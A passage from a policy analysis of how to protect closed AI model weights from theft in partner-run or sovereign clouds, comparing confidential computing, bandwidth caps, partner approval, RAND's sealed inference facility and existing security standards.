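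Thiergart and colleagues are sceptical of the commercial hardware for similar reasons. In their draft, they call for accelerators that can deny the host access on their own and detect tampering, perhaps by erasing their contents. They also warn that approved programs might leak weights when run in unexpected combinations, which current chips do not prevent. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer signing a contract now could not rely on them.

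Supporters of confidential computing do not present it as enough by itself either. The design Pattern Labs wrote with Anthropic requires the service provider to separately guarantee restricted operator access.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

The most useful addition may be a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose this limit, which needs no new chips, so that a thief who got past every other defence would still need an impractically long time to copy the weights. This works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

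The draft sets no figure for the limit, but as a rough example, a connection capped at one megabit a second could serve about 1,500 people at once if each received 20 four-byte tokens a second. Copying a two-terabyte model over that connection would take about 185 days, or about 19 days if the thief first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, as RAND advises defenders to assume.

A service for 150,000 simultaneous users would need 100 times the capacity. At that speed, someone could copy out the full model in under two days and the compressed one in less than five hours. This kind of limit therefore suits a ministry's private service much better than a public one.

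The limit would stop a criminal who broke in over the network, and probably an administrator working alone, but a partner under orders from its government could run another cable or carry out a disk. The limit therefore raises the ratings of the developer-held-key arrangement against criminals and single employees but barely changes its rating against the host state.

Contracts can add a penalty for theft. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that American deals in the Gulf tie weights to protected hardware, track chips and workloads, and include "snapback" clauses that restore restrictions after a violation. The threat of losing future chips might deter a host state that values them, but restoring restrictions would not recover weights that had already been copied.

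### Approval by the partner, and what sovereignty adds

Requiring the partner to approve each vendor session mainly protects customers. Whyman's December 2025 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, questions how much such controls achieve, arguing that sovereign clouds offer greater control but not greater technical security. The encryption and access software are essentially the same as in an ordinary commercial cloud, but a government gains more visibility and political control, and therefore more trust.

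Whyman thinks governments often pay too much for sovereign clouds. Singapore's government found that its dedicated cloud cost two and a half times as much as the commercial one. The dedicated cloud opened with about 20 major services, while leading clouds have more than 200 groups of services. Amazon's separate cloud for American government work typically costs at least 20 per cent more than its ordinary regions. Whyman would have governments make full use of ordinary security tools first, reserve sovereign clouds for government work whose risks justify the cost, and avoid rules based on who owns the provider. He treats clouds for classified data as a separate case.

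His argument is a fair reply to the claim that a local operator makes a cloud harder to hack. It is less reassuring about model weights, which he does not discuss in this connection. If two clouds have the same technical defences, they can still differ in who has the authority to get past them, and that is most of what worries a developer when it hands a model to another company.

Approval could also bring a modest benefit. Suppose Microsoft ran the Azure machines that held OpenAI's weights, and a German company had to approve each Microsoft engineer's session. A dishonest engineer would then have to deceive a second company, which would help OpenAI as much as it would help any ministry. Approval adds this protection only while the approving company, unlike S3NS, has no administrator accounts of its own.

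Adding controls can create problems. Whyman reports that a sovereign cloud can have more than 250 additional controls to manage, and Thiergart argued in her talk that a more complex system gives attackers more to target. There is stronger evidence that cost is a problem. Whyman counts an early version of Cloud Deutschland, presumably the T-Systems trusteeship, among the sovereign projects that became stranded investments.

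### The case for local partners

In *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), CNAS, another Washington think tank, argues for giving local companies a role in a US government programme that helps American firms sell packages of chips, software and models abroad. It argues that governments now expect their own industry to take part, and that a strategy with no room for that "will not be credible" to them. Local firms also have relationships with officials and regulatory knowledge that an American company might take years to build. In Honduras, for example, the Californian firm MeetKai worked through Hondutel, the state telecoms company. CNAS wants the programme to favour proposals with credible local partners when it awards financial support.

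CNAS describes local firms as partners for services and deployment within a stack that American companies lead. That sounds more like installing systems and supporting users than administering the underlying machines, so CNAS would not necessarily favor giving such a partner access to a closed model's weights.

CNAS also recommends confidential computing, so that governments can use AI on private data without showing it to the cloud provider. By April 2026, at least two American cloud companies offered it in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. Because it costs more, CNAS suggests that the programme pay part of the difference for sensitive work such as health and defence. The same hardware could hide a developer's weights from a local operator, so the subsidy could also help protect weights, though CNAS does not make that argument.

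CNAS suggests offering leading closed models to "trusted overseas markets" and having American companies supply openly published ones where governments demand more control, after testing that the open models do not help people do dangerous things. With an open model, a partner can run the whole cloud and hold every key because there are no secret weights to steal, but the buyer gives up some performance.

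Supporters of full licensing could reply that the partner's continued dependence on the American vendor gives the vendor leverage over it. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, surveyed sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that the products often rearrange dependence on those companies without ending it. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure, which remain American-controlled or of American origin even when local companies build the facilities.

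But that hold is mostly the power to stop sending updates and parts, which might discourage open theft but would not reveal theft done in secret.

A full licence would also raise concerns in a standard supplier review. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on has reviewers consider whether a supplier is under foreign ownership, control or influence, as every operating partner is from an American developer's point of view. The ownership that such a review would flag counts in S3NS's favour under the French rules, because the two assessments protect different parties' assets.

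### RAND's sealed facility

RAND's sealed facility, which it calls a secure inference data centre, removes most of the operator's work. The site does nothing but run finished models. Its designers split the system into strictly separate partitions connected by data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. They also want engineers to prove mathematically that the protocols between partitions behave as specified. Their method covers everything from the overall concept to the circuits and leaves out every feature the job does not need.

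Nobody can extract weights through a link that only carries questions in, and an administrator cannot install a program that copies them if the software cannot be changed. The answers still have to get out, so the outgoing path most needs guarding, and a strict limit on its data rate would help.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, explain the thinking behind a site of this kind. Steve Comer works at RAND and William Young is a security consultant, and in March 2026 they presented the trade-offs they had settled on for a data centre that must withstand a state:

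- The service tolerates delays and interruptions.
- The software is fixed and the site has no networking.
- Engineers build the system for one purpose.
- Few materials come in, and few people work on site.

They compared the result to a factory and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". They were not discussing partner-run clouds, but S3NS's platform is a general-purpose cloud with many controls added, so their conclusion is relevant to all three arrangements in the table that use such a cloud with a partner.

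This design has considerable drawbacks. A ministry could not easily connect the model to its live databases or let it search the web, and it would keep an ageing model until someone physically replaced it. The developer would have as little remote control over the model as Google has at an air-gapped Gemini site. A partner would have very little to sell beyond the one service. RAND accepts that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It urges interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping.

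In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether anyone could keep serving a model at all at SL5. A year later, RAND answered that they can, for a narrow set of uses.

### Would it hold against the host state?

A sealed facility is least secure when the government that wants the weights also controls the land. A foreign intelligence service has to get in and out unnoticed, but the host country's police could remove the staff and let technicians work on the hardware for months. The weights would then be safe only if the machines erased their keys when opened or lost them when the power went off.

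RAND and the SL5 task force seem to disagree about which technology is ready. RAND holds that its design needs only proven technology, while Thiergart and colleagues find that current accelerators fall short of SL5. This is probably partly because their draft also covers training and research, which need far more flexible machines. RAND can also rely on the building and its isolation to make up for weaknesses in the chips. That works well when the developer or its own government guards the building. In a partner's building, the people who provide that protection answer to the host state, so the table lists the design as only fair there.

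Outside guards or cameras that report abroad would help, because anyone taking the weights would have to do it openly. Legal protection might also help. Whyman describes "data embassies", in which a country stores backups abroad but keeps full legal control of them. Estonia and Monaco have them in Luxembourg, and Bahrain has created the legal framework to host them. A host state could in principle give a sealed AI facility similar protection. But the existing data embassies belong to governments, and a state that wanted the weights badly enough could break the agreement.

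### What existing certificates can prove

A developer that chose one of these arrangements would struggle to check that its partner was following it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined widely used security standards, including ISO 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, and found that they were not designed for training AI models. They do not define weights as a critical asset or give auditors a shared vocabulary for weight theft. The foundation, a US think tank, stresses that the standards work well for the systems they were written for, and recommends adding AI-specific rules to them. Thiergart and colleagues have done this for SP 800-53.

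Bleu's ISO 27001 certificate and G42's use of SP 800-53 are therefore weak evidence that an administrator could not copy a model.

The Foundation for American Innovation also limited its analysis to data centres with one owner and one tenant that train models. It expects the problems to multiply with other ownership models and at sites that run finished models, and a partner-run cloud serving a closed model differs in both ways. The foundation recommends treating the management network, including the controllers that Guo and Tomlinson describe, as among the most sensitive parts of the site, and this advice carries over well to partner-run clouds. For a developer negotiating with a partner, that means asking who can log in to those controllers as well as who holds the key.

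Guo and Tomlinson agree that AI data centres lack established standards. NIST took public comments on their draft until 25 September 2026 and intends to build later guidelines on it.

IAPS proposes that governments develop a security standard in stages, from current best practice up to protection against attacks by advanced states, and then base procurement and export requirements on it. An export condition could, for example, require the developer to control both key release and the list of approved software wherever a foreign company runs the machines. The US government could still attach such a condition to Humain's chip licences, or to any approval that G42 needs after its exemption expires.
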